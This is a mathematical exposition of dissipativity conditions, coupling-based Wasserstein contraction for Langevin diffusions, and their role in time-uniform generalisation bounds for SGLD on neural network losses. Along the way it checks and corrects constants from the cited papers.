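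⟨∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ m‖θ − θ′‖² − K for all θ and θ′.

This concerns the distance between two runs, and it guarantees that the gradients pull them together once they are more than √(K/m) apart.

The strictest version has no slack. With K = 0 the two-point form is just m-strong convexity. Huh and Rebeschini (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume a condition of this kind, which they call uniform dissipativity. It also covers noise that varies with the parameters. For an equation with drift −∇f and noise matrix G(θ), the version they use requires

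2⟨∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ α‖θ − θ′‖² + ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖²,

where the last norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. That term is never negative, so the loss on every minibatch must be at least α/2-strongly convex. The paper nevertheless describes its setting as non-convex.

The condition without slack implies the two-point form, which in turn implies the one-point form. For the second implication, set θ′ = 0 and let g = ‖∇f(0)‖. Then

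⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ ≥ m‖θ‖² − K − g‖θ‖ ≥ (m/2)‖θ‖² − K − g²/(2m).

Neither implication can be reversed. The two-valley loss (θ² − 1)²/4 is not convex, but it satisfies the two-point form with m = 1 and K = 4. For the other direction, take two parameters u and v and the loss

f(u, v) = (u² + v²)/2 + 2u²v²/(u² + v²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

Doubling both parameters multiplies f by four, and any function that scales this way satisfies ⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ = 2f(θ). This is at least ‖θ‖², so the one-point form holds with m = 1 and b = 0. The gradient is also Lipschitz. But the two-point form fails. The squared distance between the points (2t, t) and (t, 2t) is 2t², while their inner product in the two-point form is −2.48t², so no fixed K satisfies the inequality for every t. Gradient descent moves both points inwards while moving them apart sideways, even though the loss has a single minimum and no other critical point.

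Zhu and colleagues describe their class as losses whose gradient grows in radial directions outside a compact set. That description fits the one-point form better, since the loss just given grows radially everywhere but is not in their class. Their class also contains losses that are non-convex arbitrarily far out, such as θ²/2 + 2cos θ. Its curvature, 1 − 2cos θ, is negative near every multiple of 2π, yet it satisfies the two-point form with m = ½ and K = 8. They mention that strong convexity outside a ball is sufficient for a loss to be in the class. If the ball has radius R, the curvature outside it is at least γ and the gradient is M-Lipschitz, then the two-point form holds with m = γ/2 and K = 2R²(γ + M)²/γ.

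### What the one-point form guarantees

The first consequence is that the parameters have bounded moments for all time. Take the equation dθ = −∇f(θ) dt + √(2/β) dB in d dimensions. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such equations, has an extra term because the squared noise does not average out: over a time dt it adds (2/β) dt per coordinate. Hence

d‖θ‖² = −2⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ dt + (2d/β) dt + 2√(2/β)⟨θ, dB⟩.

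The last term has mean zero. Taking expectations and inserting the one-point form gives

(d/dt) E‖θₜ‖² ≤ −2m E‖θₜ‖² + 2b + 2d/β,

and therefore

E‖θₜ‖² ≤ e^(−2mt) E‖θ₀‖² + (b + d/β)/m.

Raginsky and colleagues prove this bound, and Farghly and Rebeschini extend the argument to higher moments. For p ≥ 2, once the effect of the starting point has faded, the remaining contribution to E‖θₜ‖^p is at most (2b/m + 2(p + d − 2)/(βm))^(p/2). At p = 2 this is twice the bound above, because the argument treats all p together. The argument still works when the algorithm draws a new minibatch, since every minibatch has the same m and b.

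The bound does not confine the parameters tightly. With a million parameters, β = 10⁴ and m = 0.01, the noise term d/(βm) alone allows a norm of 100. Dissipativity alone is not enough for the discrete algorithm, because a long step can overshoot the origin. For SGLD, Raginsky and colleagues also assume an M-Lipschitz gradient and a learning rate below both 1 and m/(4M²).

Dissipativity also bounds the critical points. The gradient is zero at any local minimum, maximum or saddle point, so 0 ≥ m‖θ‖² − b and therefore ‖θ‖ ≤ √(b/m). Without noise, gradient flow from θ₀ brings the squared norm below b/m + ε within time (1/(2m)) ln(‖θ₀‖²/ε).

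Dissipativity barely constrains the loss inside the ball of radius √(b/m), where, as Raginsky and colleagues point out, there can be arbitrarily many critical points. If the gradient is M-Lipschitz, the loss on the straight line between two minima rises at most 2Mb/m above either of them. The time noise needs to cross a barrier can grow exponentially with β times the barrier's height, so dissipativity alone allows very slow contraction.

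Farghly and Rebeschini call the condition fairly restrictive because it requires all local minima to be close to the origin. How close depends on b, which can be large. For example, wherever its minimum a lies, ½‖θ − a‖² satisfies the one-point form with m = ½ and b = ‖a‖²/2. So a distant minimum makes the constants worse but doesn't violate the assumption. The two-point form does not depend on the choice of origin.

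### Weight decay

Weight decay makes a Lipschitz loss dissipative by supplying the growth that its gradient lacks. Let f(θ) = f₀(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where f₀ is L-Lipschitz, so that ‖∇f₀‖ ≤ L. Writing r = ‖θ‖,

⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ = λr² + ⟨θ, ∇f₀(θ)⟩ ≥ λr² − Lr ≥ (λ/2)r² − L²/(2λ).

The last step uses Lr ≤ λr²/2 + L²/(2λ). This gives m = λ/2 and b = L²/(2λ), the values that Raginsky and colleagues state without proof. All critical points then lie within L/λ of the origin. Giving up half of λ yields the smallest such radius.

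The two-point form follows in the same way. Two gradients of f₀ differ by at most 2L, so with r = ‖θ − θ′‖

⟨∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ λr² − 2Lr ≥ (λ/2)r² − 2L²/λ.

The slack is K = 2L²/λ. The middle expression, which also appears in Farghly and Rebeschini's proof, is positive when r exceeds 2L/λ.

With ordinary weight decay, these constants are large. For L = 1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, b is 1,000 and K is 4,000. The critical points may lie up to 2,000 from the origin. The gradients are guaranteed to pull two runs together only when the runs are more than 4,000 apart, so at smaller distances contraction has to come from the noise.

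### Which networks qualify

When a network has one hidden layer, a bounded smooth activation such as tanh, and fixed output weights, training changes only the hidden layer, and predictions on bounded data stay between fixed limits. The gradient of the squared loss is then a product of bounded factors, and the second derivatives are bounded too. The loss is therefore Lipschitz and smooth, and adding any weight decay λ > 0 makes it dissipative in both the one-point and the two-point sense.

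Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, study two-layer networks with fixed output weights, for any width and any training data. They prove that if weight decay is above a certain threshold, the long-run law π of the Langevin equation satisfies a Poincaré inequality, meaning that for some constant C, the variance of any smooth function g under π is at most C times the mean of ‖∇g‖². This is equivalent to exponentially fast convergence to π in a mean-square sense. The threshold does not grow with the width, and it is small if the inputs or the output weights are small. In their experiments with tanh networks on a regression task, training and test error fell at every width but at different speeds, which they take as evidence that weight decay does not dominate training. They also review how sampling theory has moved since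 2019 from dissipativity to inequalities of this kind, which are conditions on π itself.

Few people train networks with the output weights frozen. The smallest model of training two layers at once is a product of two weights,

f(u, v) = (uv − y)²/2, with ∇f = (uv − y)·(v, u).

Its second-derivative matrix has v² and u² on the diagonal and 2uv − y off it, so the curvature grows without limit and no constant M works on the whole plane. The minima form the hyperbola uv = y, because multiplying u by a constant and dividing v by it leaves the prediction unchanged. The loss is not dissipative, because this hyperbola is unbounded and a dissipative loss has all its minima in a ball.

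Weight decay makes the one-point form hold in this model. Without the penalty, ⟨θ, ∇f⟩ = 2uv(uv − y), which is at least −y²/2, so adding the penalty gives the one-point form with m = λ and b = y²/2. But the curvature is still unbounded, and the two-point form fails for every λ. For the points (s + 1, s − 1) and (s − 1, s + 1), its inner product, including the penalty, is 8(λ + y + 1 − s²), which tends to minus infinity as s grows.

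The same calculation works for deep ReLU networks, whose activation is max(0, x). Without bias terms, the output ŷ of an H-layer network scales as the power H of the weights, so ⟨θ, ∇ŷ⟩ = Hŷ wherever the gradient exists. For the squared loss

⟨θ, ∇f⟩ = Hŷ(ŷ − y) ≥ −Hy²/4,

and with weight decay the one-point form holds with m = λ and b = Hy²/4. For 20 layers and labels between −1 and 1, b is at most 5, whatever the width. For the logistic loss, b is about 0.28H. What excludes these networks from the contraction theorems is smoothness: the gradient jumps where a ReLU switches on, and between the jumps its slope is unbounded. The two-point form fails as well, because a single path of active units behaves like the product uv.

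Bounded activations do worse here when training changes both layers. Lovas, Lytras and colleagues (2020), in *Taming neural networks with TUSLA*, give an example with a single neuron, input 1 and label 0:

f(u, v) = (v·arctan(u + s))² + (λ/2)(u² + v²),

where s is a fixed offset. Their printed arctangent values are wrong, but the conclusion is right. Take s = −4 and u = 3, so that the arctangent is −π/4 and its slope is ½. Then

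⟨θ, ∇f⟩ = (λ − 1.12)v² + 9λ.

For λ below 1.12, this falls without bound as v grows, so the loss is not dissipative. For larger λ, a larger offset also makes the loss non-dissipative. Even without offsets, two tanh neurons with hidden weights 0.5 and 3 and output weights in the ratio −1 to 0.6 violate the one-point form for λ below about 0.02.

Lovas and colleagues expect SGLD to diverge on this loss because the loss is not dissipative, and they report that simulations confirm this. I think the more direct cause is the step size. Continuous gradient descent without noise never increases the loss, and the loss is at least (λ/2)‖θ‖², so θ stays bounded. But the gradient grows like v², so steps with a fixed learning rate eventually overshoot.

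With normalisation layers, rescaling all the weights leaves the unpenalised loss f₀ unchanged, so ⟨θ, ∇f₀⟩ = 0 everywhere and f₀ is not dissipative. Adding weight decay gives ⟨θ, ∇f⟩ = λ‖θ‖², which is the one-point form with m = λ and b = 0. However, the penalised loss has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always lowers it and it is undefined at the origin. Near the origin, the gradient of f₀ grows like 1/‖θ‖ and its second derivatives like 1/‖θ‖², so the loss is neither Lipschitz nor smooth there. With added Gaussian noise, the moment bound becomes an equality, and E‖θ‖² converges to d/(βλ). For d ≥ 2, the solution of the Langevin equation never reaches the origin, but this does not provide the global constant M that the theorems assume.

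The table assumes bounded data and, in the last two columns, a small positive λ.

| Network | Lipschitz loss before penalty | Lipschitz gradient | One-point form | Two-point form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, tanh, output weights fixed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two layers, tanh, both trained | no | no | can fail | no |
| Deep ReLU, no biases, squared loss | no | no | yes | no |
| Scale-invariant | not near the origin | not near the origin | yes, with b = 0 | no |

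### Changing the training problem instead

One repair is to project the parameters back onto a ball of radius R after every step. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so Farghly and Rebeschini's Wasserstein bound carries over to projected SGLD. In their remark on projection, they require only a compact set. This is not enough, because projection onto a set of two points can move nearby parameters far apart. They also assume that the loss is well behaved everywhere. If it isn't, one can replace it outside the ball with a smooth Lipschitz extension, since the projected algorithm never evaluates a gradient there.

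The constants then depend on R. For the product loss with y = 1 and R = 10, the gradient norm can reach 510 and M is 151. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the slack K = 2L²/λ is about 10⁹. The projection also excludes any solution outside the ball. If R is well below √(d/(βλ)), the typical norm that noise and weight decay produce, the projection will probably act at almost every step.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit c to length c. If the algorithm clips the gradient of the loss but not the weight decay, the derivation for Lipschitz losses applies with c in place of L, so the drift is dissipative with m = λ/2 and b = c²/(2λ). Clipping does not guarantee smoothness. In the product example, gradients close to the hyperbola are too short to be clipped, but their slope still grows like ‖θ‖². Clipping can also move the solution. Suppose four examples have gradients 3, −1, −1 and −1,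 which sum to zero. After each is clipped to length 1, they sum to −2, so the algorithm leaves a point where the training loss was stationary. A clipped gradient is also not, in general, the gradient of any loss, so the usual formula for the long-run distribution, a density proportional to exp(−βF), does not apply.

Lovas and colleagues keep the fast-growing gradient and change both the penalty and the step. They show that for n hidden layers with bounded smooth activations and the squared loss, the gradients at θ and θ′ differ by at most a constant times (1 + ‖θ‖ + ‖θ′‖)^(2n+1)·‖θ − θ′‖. Ordinary weight decay may be too weak against such growth. They replace it by the penalty

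(c/(2r + 2))‖θ‖^(2r+2), with r ≥ n + 2,

which guarantees the one-point form. For two hidden layers this is at least a tenth power. Their algorithm, called TUSLA, then divides the penalised gradient by 1 + √η‖θ‖^(2r), a device known as taming. Near the origin this changes little. Far out, the numerator is close to cθ‖θ‖^(2r), so one step shrinks θ by roughly the fraction c√η and cannot overshoot. For this algorithm they prove that the W₁ distance to the long-run law of the penalised problem is at most of order √η, plus a term that decays exponentially with training time. The constants grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

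The new penalty can be large. With c = 0.01 and a tenth power, it reaches 1 at a norm of 2 and 10⁷ at a norm of 10. To keep it below 1 at a norm of 100, c must be at most 10⁻¹⁹. The proved value of b is much larger than it needs to be. In the paper's notation, A is the average size of the constant in the growth bound for the gradient, and b = (3A)^(2n+4)/c^(2n+3). For n = 2, A = 1 and c = 0.01, this is about 7 × 10¹⁷, but maximising the relevant polynomial directly shows that about 6,100 is enough.

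The paper tests TUSLA on one-dimensional objectives, starting at θ = 1,000 with a learning rate of 0.05. SGLD diverged within five steps. TUSLA and Adam both found the minimum when the steepest term of the objective was a fourth power, but only TUSLA found it when that term was a 52nd power. Adam may have failed because of numerical overflow, since it squares the gradient, and at this starting point the square is above 10³⁰⁹, more than a standard double-precision number can hold. The experiment shows that taming prevents overshooting from a remote start, but it does not test whether a real network can still fit its data under the tenth-power penalty.

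## How two copies of the same diffusion are made to contract

Contraction compares two copies of the diffusion that train on the same dataset and differ only in where they start. On its own it does not cover a change of example. Write U for the training loss, including any penalty, and let X solve the Langevin equation

dX = −∇U(X) dt + √(2/β) dB.

A second copy Y solves the same equation from a different starting law. The aim is a bound

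W₁(law of Xₜ, law of Yₜ) ≤ C e^(−ct) W₁(law of X₀, law of Y₀),

with constants C and c that hold for all starting laws. Since W₁ is a minimum over couplings, any coupling of the two copies gives an upper bound, and the work lies in finding a good one.

### Sharing the noise

The simplest choice is synchronous coupling, in which the same Brownian motion drives both copies. The noise then cancels in the difference X − Y, and the distance r = ‖X − Y‖ follows an ordinary differential equation:

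dr/dt = −⟨∇U(X) − ∇U(Y), X − Y⟩/r.

If U is m-strongly convex, the right-hand side is at most −mr, so r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt) on every path. Every W_p therefore contracts at rate m, with C = 1. This bound does not depend on the noise, so it also holds for gradient flow.

The two-valley loss U(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 defeats the argument. For this loss

dr/dt = r(1 − X² − XY − Y²),

which is positive when both copies are near 0, the top of the barrier. A cleverer coupling would not prevent this early growth. Monmarché (2022), in *Wasserstein contraction and Poincaré inequalities for elliptic diffusions with high diffusivity*, recalls a theorem of Sturm and von Renesse: contraction with C = 1, in any W_p, holds only if the loss is strongly convex. A non-convex loss needs either C > 1 or a different way of measuring distance.

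In the long run, synchronous coupling does better than this suggests. In one dimension, two copies with the same noise never cross, so if X starts above Y, their mean distance is the difference of their means, and no coupling can make it smaller. Monmarché (2026), in *Long-time $L^p$ Wasserstein contraction for diffusion processes without global dissipativity*, concludes that in one dimension synchronous coupling always attains the best W₁ rate. With the two-valley loss, the copies eventually come together because a path spends most of its time near −1 or 1, where the curvature is positive. But the ordering argument does not give the rate, and it has no counterpart in higher dimensions. On a torus, synchronous coupling fails completely because two Brownian motions with the same increments stay the same distance apart for ever, although a different coupling makes them meet.

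### Mirroring the noise

Lindvall and Rogers introduced reflection coupling in 1986, and *Reflection couplings and contraction rates for diffusions* (Eberle, 2013) used it to derive explicit contraction rates for non-convex losses. Let e = (X − Y)/|X − Y| be the unit vector along the line joining the copies. While X receives the noise dB, Y receives (I − 2eeᵀ)dB, which is the same noise with its component along e reversed. Reflecting dB does not change its distribution, so Y is still a copy of the same diffusion. Once the copies meet, they receive the same noise and stay together.

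At right angles to e the two noises cancel, and along e they add up. The distance therefore follows

dr = −⟨∇U(X) − ∇U(Y), e⟩ dt + 2√(2/β) dW,

where W is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. So r performs a random walk with variance 8/β per unit time, on top of the drift.

This randomness does not by itself lower the mean distance. Without any drift, r is a Brownian motion that stops at 0. The copies meet with probability one, yet the mean of r never changes, because the few pairs that have not met are far apart. Eberle's remedy is to measure distance by g(r), where g is an increasing concave function with g(0) = 0. Suppose r = 1 moves to 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The mean of r stays at 1, but the mean of √r falls to 0.966. In continuous time, Itô's formula shows that the mean of g(r) changes at a rate of at most

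(4/β)g″(r) − rκ(r)g′(r),

where κ(r) is the smallest value of ⟨∇U(x) − ∇U(y), x − y⟩/r² over all pairs x, y at distance r. The first term is negative because g is concave. If the whole expression is at most −c·g(r) for every r, then the mean of g(r) decays like e^(−ct). *Subsampling Error in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Diffusions* (2023) describes the mechanism in the same way, as noise making up for decay that the drift does not supply. The criterion is still in use: *Tightening the Score Matching Gap for Diffusion Models* (2026) states it for β = 1.

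Eberle builds g in two steps. The first makes g just concave enough for the noise to offset the push wherever κ is negative. This requires the slope

φ(r) = exp(−(β/4) ∫₀ʳ s κ⁻(s) ds), with κ⁻ = max(−κ, 0).

If g′ = φ, the mean of g(r) never increases, but it need not decrease either. The second step bends g a little more, by multiplying the slope by a factor that falls from 1 to ½ as r goes from 0 to a distance R₁. Let R₀ be the distance beyond which κ is never negative. Then R₁ is the smallest distance above R₀ for which βκ(r)R₁(R₁ − R₀) ≥ 8 whenever r ≥ R₁, so that beyond R₁ the drift alone pulls strongly enough. With Φ(r) = ∫₀ʳ φ(s) ds, the resulting rate c satisfies

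1/c = (β/2) ∫₀^R₁ Φ(r)/φ(r) dr.

Eberle also shows that, for slopes of this form, any other choice of the second factor could at most double the rate. The construction requires κ to stay above a positive constant at large distances, which the two-point form of dissipativity guarantees.

The slope of g lies between φ(R₀)/2 and 1, so the Wasserstein distance W_g, which uses g(‖x − y‖) in place of ‖x − y‖, lies between φ(R₀)/2 times W₁ and W₁. W_g contracts from the start at rate c, so W₁ contracts at the same rate up to a constant factor C = 2/φ(R₀). This factor allows W₁ to grow at first, which is unavoidable for the two-valley loss.

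### A Lipschitz loss with weight decay

Let U(θ) = f₀(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where f₀ is L-Lipschitz and has an M-Lipschitz gradient, and suppose first that λ < M. The two Lipschitz constants give two lower bounds on κ:

κ(r) ≥ λ − M and κ(r) ≥ λ − 2L/r.

By the first, the drift pushes the copies apart at a rate of at most M − λ. By the second, once r exceeds R = 4L/λ, the drift pulls them together at a rate of at least λ/2. In 2021 Farghly and Rebeschini used the first bound below R and the second above it. The slope φ then never falls below

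exp(−β(M − λ)R²/8) = exp(−2βL²(M − λ)/λ²).

They call the inverse of this number c₁. The rest of the calculation is short. Since Φ(r) ≤ r and φ ≥ 1/c₁, the formula for the rate gives 1/c ≤ βR₁²c₁/4. The definition of R₁ gives R₁ ≤ R + 4/√(βλ), and so R₁² ≤ 2R² + 32/(βλ). Inserting R = 4L/λ yields their lemma: W_g contracts at rate 1/C₁, where

C₁ = c₁c₂, c₁ = exp(2βL²(M − λ)/λ²), c₂ = 8(L²β/λ + 1)/λ.

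The constants in the lemma are therefore correct for λ < M. The exponential enters the W₁ bound twice, because the prefactor is C = 2c₁. The bound falls below the initial value of W₁ only after a time C₁ ln(2c₁).

If λ ≥ M, the drift never pushes the copies apart and the exponential factor disappears. Farghly and Rebeschini then state the constant max(16L²β/λ², 2/λ) in place of C₁. Their proof gives max(4L²β/λ², 4/λ), so when 2/λ is the larger entry in the stated constant, that constant is half what the proof gives. When λ > M, synchronous coupling also gives the rate λ − M directly.

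Both bounds on κ hold for every minibatch average with the same L, M and λ, so the same function g works for all minibatches. If each minibatch required a different distance, the contraction rate would not carry over from one step of SGLD to the next.

The constant C₁ does not contain the number of parameters d, but L often depends on it. Suppose f₀ is a sum of d separate one-parameter losses, each L-Lipschitz. The sum has Lipschitz constant L√d, which multiplies the exponent in c₁ by d, although each parameter moves exactly as it would alone. Eberle handles this case by mirroring the noise in each coordinate separately and adding up the distances g(|xᵢ − yᵢ|). The whole system then contracts at the rate of its slowest coordinate, whatever d is, and this remains true if the coordinates interact weakly enough. Weights in different layers of a neural network multiply each other, so there is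 little reason to expect their interactions to be this weak.

### Barrier crossing limits the rate

We can use the two-valley loss to test whether the exponential factor is an artefact of the proof. For this loss, κ(r) = r²/4 − 1, and pairs placed symmetrically around 0 attain this value. κ is negative up to R₀ = 2, and the integral in φ gives φ(R₀) = exp(−β/4). The barrier between the valleys has height ¼, so this is exp(−β × barrier height), the factor that determines how often noise carries a particle over a barrier.

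A true contraction rate cannot be much faster. If one copy starts at −1 and the other at 1, their laws stay about 2 apart until noise has moved a good share of each across. To make this precise, let π be the long-run law of the equation and h any Lipschitz function. If W₁ contracts at rate c, then the covariance between h(X₀) and h(Xₜ), for a copy that starts from π, decays at least as fast as e^(−ct). But the Langevin equation is reversible, which makes this covariance a mixture of decaying exponentials, and the mean decay rate in the mixture is E‖∇h‖²/(β Var h), with both moments taken under π. By Jensen's inequality the mixture decays no faster than a single exponential with the mean rate. Hence

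c ≤ E‖∇h‖²/(β Var h) for every such h.

Now let h be −1 in the left valley and 1 in the right one, and let it rise linearly over the strip |θ| ≤ 1/√β. Its gradient is zero outside the strip, and the strip has probability of order exp(−β/4) under π. For large β, the right-hand side is below exp(−β/4).

At β = 40, Eberle's integral guarantees a relaxation time 1/c of about 110,000 for this loss. This is about twice the true value of about 51,000, which comes from the standard formula for the mean time to cross a barrier. Eberle compares the guaranteed and true rates for a loss with constant curvature −a on an interval of width R centred at the top of the barrier. The barrier is at least aR²/8 high, and the relaxation rate is at most of order exp(−βaR²/8). With a = M − λ, this is the factor in c₁. This exponential dependence also occurs in higher dimensions. In the 2022 paper, Monmarché points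 out that the constants must grow exponentially as the noise weakens whenever a loss has several isolated local minima.

So the exponential dependence on β is real, but the exponent in c₁ is larger than it needs to be. Farghly and Rebeschini allow the drift to push at the full rate M − λ all the way to R = 4L/λ. Their own second bound already limits the push from r = 2L/M onwards and rules it out beyond 2L/λ. If one uses the better of the two bounds at every distance when computing φ, and leaves the rest of the proof alone, then c₁ becomes

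exp(βL²(M − λ)/(2λM)).

The exponent is 4M/λ times smaller than before. For example, when L = M = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, e^180 becomes e^4.5.

This exponent is the best possible given only L, M and λ. The one-dimensional loss that equals −Mθ²/2 for |θ| ≤ L/M, and falls linearly with slope of size L on both sides beyond that, has exactly the assumed Lipschitz constants. Adding weight decay creates two valleys, at −L/λ and L/λ, separated by a barrier of height L²(M − λ)/(2λM). The improved exponent is β times this height. For small λ the barrier is about L²/(2λ) high, so in the worst case halving the weight decay squares the contraction time, up to lower-order factors. The barriers in an actual training loss may be much lower, but a proof would need to know more about the loss than these three constants to use that.

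### Noise in every direction

Reflection works only if there is noise along the line joining the copies. That line can point in any direction, so Eberle assumes an invertible noise matrix. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the smallest noise variance in any direction replaces 2/β in the general bound.

Farghly and Rebeschini's contraction lemma needs a positive lower bound on the noise in every direction, and its constants must depend on this bound. They remark that the lemma also holds for Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix of operator norm 1, including singular ones, but a loss with two valleys along a direction without noise is a counterexample. Two copies that start in different valleys follow gradient flow in that direction and never approach each other, and no coupling can change this because their laws stay apart.

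Contraction is sometimes possible even when noise reaches some coordinates only indirectly. *On Couplings for Kinetic Langevin Diffusions* (Bou-Rabee, Cox and Schieven, 2026) reviews the case of a particle whose velocity receives noise directly but whose position does not. None of the couplings designed for noise in every coordinate carries over directly. The known W₁ results use synchronous coupling in some regions and reflection coupling in others.

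### When only the one-point form holds

The one-point form of dissipativity, ⟨θ, ∇U(θ)⟩ ≥ m‖θ‖² − b, pulls each copy back toward the origin when it is far away, but it does not guarantee that κ(r) is positive at large r. For the earlier example (u² + v²)/2 + 2u²v²/(u² + v²), κ is at most −1.24 at every distance. The slope φ then falls to zero so quickly that g stays bounded, and nothing makes g(r) shrink once the copies are far apart.

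Two copies that are far apart cannot both be near the origin, however, and the one-point form pulls a distant copy back. Eberle, Guillin and Zimmer (2016), in *Quantitative Harris type theorems for diffusions and McKean-Vlasov processes*, use this by multiplying g by a weight that grows with the distance from the origin. In the version that Farghly and Rebeschini take over, the cost of moving x to y is

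ρ(x, y) = g(‖x − y‖)(1 + 2ε + ε‖x‖² + ε‖y‖²),

where ε is small and g is constant beyond some distance R. When the copies are close, the concavity of g produces the shrinkage, as before. When they are more than R apart, g no longer changes, but the pull towards the origin makes the weight fall on average.

The same noise drives both factors of ρ, so Itô's formula adds a cross term. With mirrored noise this term equals (8ε/β)·r·g′(r), and g needs some extra concavity to offset it. W_ρ, the smallest mean of ρ over all couplings, then contracts exponentially.

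The guaranteed rate is much worse than for a Lipschitz loss with weight decay. The distance R has to be large enough for the pull towards the origin to win beyond it. Write A = βb + βm + d. The recipe of Eberle and colleagues then gives

R = 2√(2A(1 + 1/(βm)) − 1),

so R² is more than 8d(1 + 1/(βm)). Farghly and Rebeschini print a formula without the inner factor 2, and with β multiplying d instead of b. The slope of g falls to about exp(−βMR²/8 − 2R), and βMR²/8 is more than Md(β + 1/m). Since M is at least m, the guaranteed rate is at most about e^(−d), whatever the value of β. According to Eberle and colleagues, such exponential dependence on the dimension is unavoidable under assumptions this general. For convex losses, their rate is of order 1/d.

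The cost ρ is symmetric and is zero only when x = y, but it is a semimetric rather than a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, with g(r) = min(r, 10) and ε = 1 on the line, ρ(−10, 1) = 1,040, while ρ(−10, 0) + ρ(0, 1) = 1,030 + 4 = 1,034. Farghly and Rebeschini prove a weaker inequality that multiplies the second term of the sum by an extra factor, but this factor contains 1/φ and is therefore exponentially large. Stability proofs need such an inequality at every step because they compare the two runs through a third process.

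W₁ is at most a constant times W_ρ, so contraction in W_ρ implies that W₁ decays. The bound holds because ρ is at least a constant times ‖x − y‖ for copies closer than R, and for copies further apart the weight itself grows at least in proportion to their distance. There is no such bound in the other direction, because ρ between x and a point a small distance s away is about 2ε‖x‖²s, which grows without limit as x moves away from the origin. Farghly and Rebeschini's statement that W_ρ can't be compared directly with any standard Wasserstein distance is true only in this second direction. Since a small change to the gradient need not be small in W_ρ, they control it with W₂ and the fourth moments of the parameters.

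Eberle and colleagues give an alternative distance that does satisfy the triangle inequality, in which the terms ε(1 + ‖x‖²) and ε(1 + ‖y‖²) are added to g instead of multiplying it. But this distance does not tend to zero as x approaches y, so it is nearly the same for a tiny displacement as for a moderate one.

### Why contraction in W₂ is harder

Losses with quadratic growth are easier to control through W₂ than through W₁, and Raginsky and colleagues used W₂ in their stability argument for the long-run law. Reflection coupling does not give contraction in W₂, because r², the squared distance between the copies, is convex in r, so noise in r increases the mean of r². If the copies start a small distance s apart and we ignore the drift, they have probability s of reaching distance 1 before they meet. When they have either met or reached distance 1, the mean of r is still s, but the mean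 of r² has risen from s² to s. For s = 0.0001, the root mean square distance grows from 0.0001 to 0.01. The same problem arises for any function of r that behaves like r² for small r. Earlier results for non-convex losses therefore bound W₂ at time t by a decaying factor times the larger of W₂ and √W₁ at time 0. When the initial distance is small, its square root is much larger.

In the 2022 paper, Monmarché returned to synchronous coupling, which adds no noise to r, and multiplied the cost ‖x − y‖² by a weight that is larger in the non-convex region. Since the noise keeps moving the copies out of that region, the weight falls on average while they are inside it, and this offsets the growth of the distance. The theorem gives contraction in W₂ if the noise is strong enough and the drift pulls together any two points when at least one lies outside a fixed ball. For the two-valley loss, the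 stated noise condition holds only if 1/β is above roughly 5,000, although the barrier is only ¼ high. Monmarché did not try to optimise the threshold, but noted that the method needs one.

The 2026 paper determines exactly when synchronous coupling works. Monmarché shows that the worst ratio between later and initial distance always occurs for copies that start arbitrarily close together, so it is enough to study the linearised equation

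dv/dt = −∇²U(X)v

along a single path X. W_p contracts if the mean of ‖v‖^p eventually falls below its initial value for every starting point and direction. In one dimension, the long-run growth rate of this mean is the largest eigenvalue of an explicit differential operator, and a computer can approximate it. Monmarché did so for the double well x² + 2exp(−x²), and for a version with many small ripples. For p = 1 the rate was negative at every noise level, as the earlier theory requires. For every p above 1, it was positive when the noise was weak.

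A rough estimate explains this. Let the curvature at the top of the barrier be −a. With weak noise, a path stays near the top for a time t with probability about e^(−at), and in that time v grows by a factor of e^(at). These paths contribute about e^((p−1)at) to the mean of ‖v‖^p. For p = 1 the growth and the low probability cancel, leaving only the slow decay through barrier crossing, but for p = 2 the mean grows exponentially.

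The same paper proves W_p contraction without requiring strong noise if the curvature is only slightly negative inside a ball and bounded below by a positive constant outside it, and if the long-run law puts enough mass outside a somewhat larger ball. The constants do not depend on the dimension. The other constants limit how negative the curvature may be, so the theorem does not cover deep valleys. It is an open question whether another coupling could give W₂ contraction for a double well with weak noise.

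## From contraction to a generalisation bound that does not grow with training time

Contraction concerns two copies that train on the same data, while stability compares runs on neighbouring datasets. To see how the two are connected, take a loss for which everything has an exact solution, f(θ, z) = ½‖θ − z‖². The gradient of the training loss is θ − z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the dataset, so the Langevin equation is

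dX = −(X − z̄) dt + √(2/β) dB.

Let X train on S and X′ on S′, where S′ has z′ in place of z. Start both runs at the same point and let them share the Brownian motion. The noise cancels in the difference, which obeys

d(X − X′)/dt = −(X − X′) + (z − z′)/n,

and therefore

Xₜ − X′ₜ = ((z − z′)/n)(1 − e^(−t)).

The distance between two runs on the same data would shrink like e^(−t). Here the datasets differ in one example, so the runs start together and move apart until the gap levels off at ‖z − z′‖/n. The changed example keeps pushing them apart, while contraction makes the effect of each earlier push fade. No other coupling gives a smaller gap, because the means of the two laws differ by this amount. If the starting point does not depend on the data, the expected generalisation error is exactly (1 − e^(−t))τ²/n, where τ² is the mean squared distance of an example from its expected value.

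### Boundedness without the factor 1/n

A gap that levels off is not in itself much of an achievement. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz and training adds weight decay λ. Take any two datasets, even ones with no example in common, and let the runs share their noise and their minibatch indices. The unpenalised gradients have length at most L, so they push the runs apart at a rate of at most 2L. The penalty pulls them together at rate λr, where r is their distance. Hence

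dr/dt ≤ 2L − λr, and so r ≤ (2L/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The stability constant is therefore at most 2L²/λ at all times. This bound requires neither a smooth loss nor noise. It also holds for plain SGD, since one step gives rₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ)rₜ + 2ηL when ηλ ≤ 1, and this recursion has the same limit.

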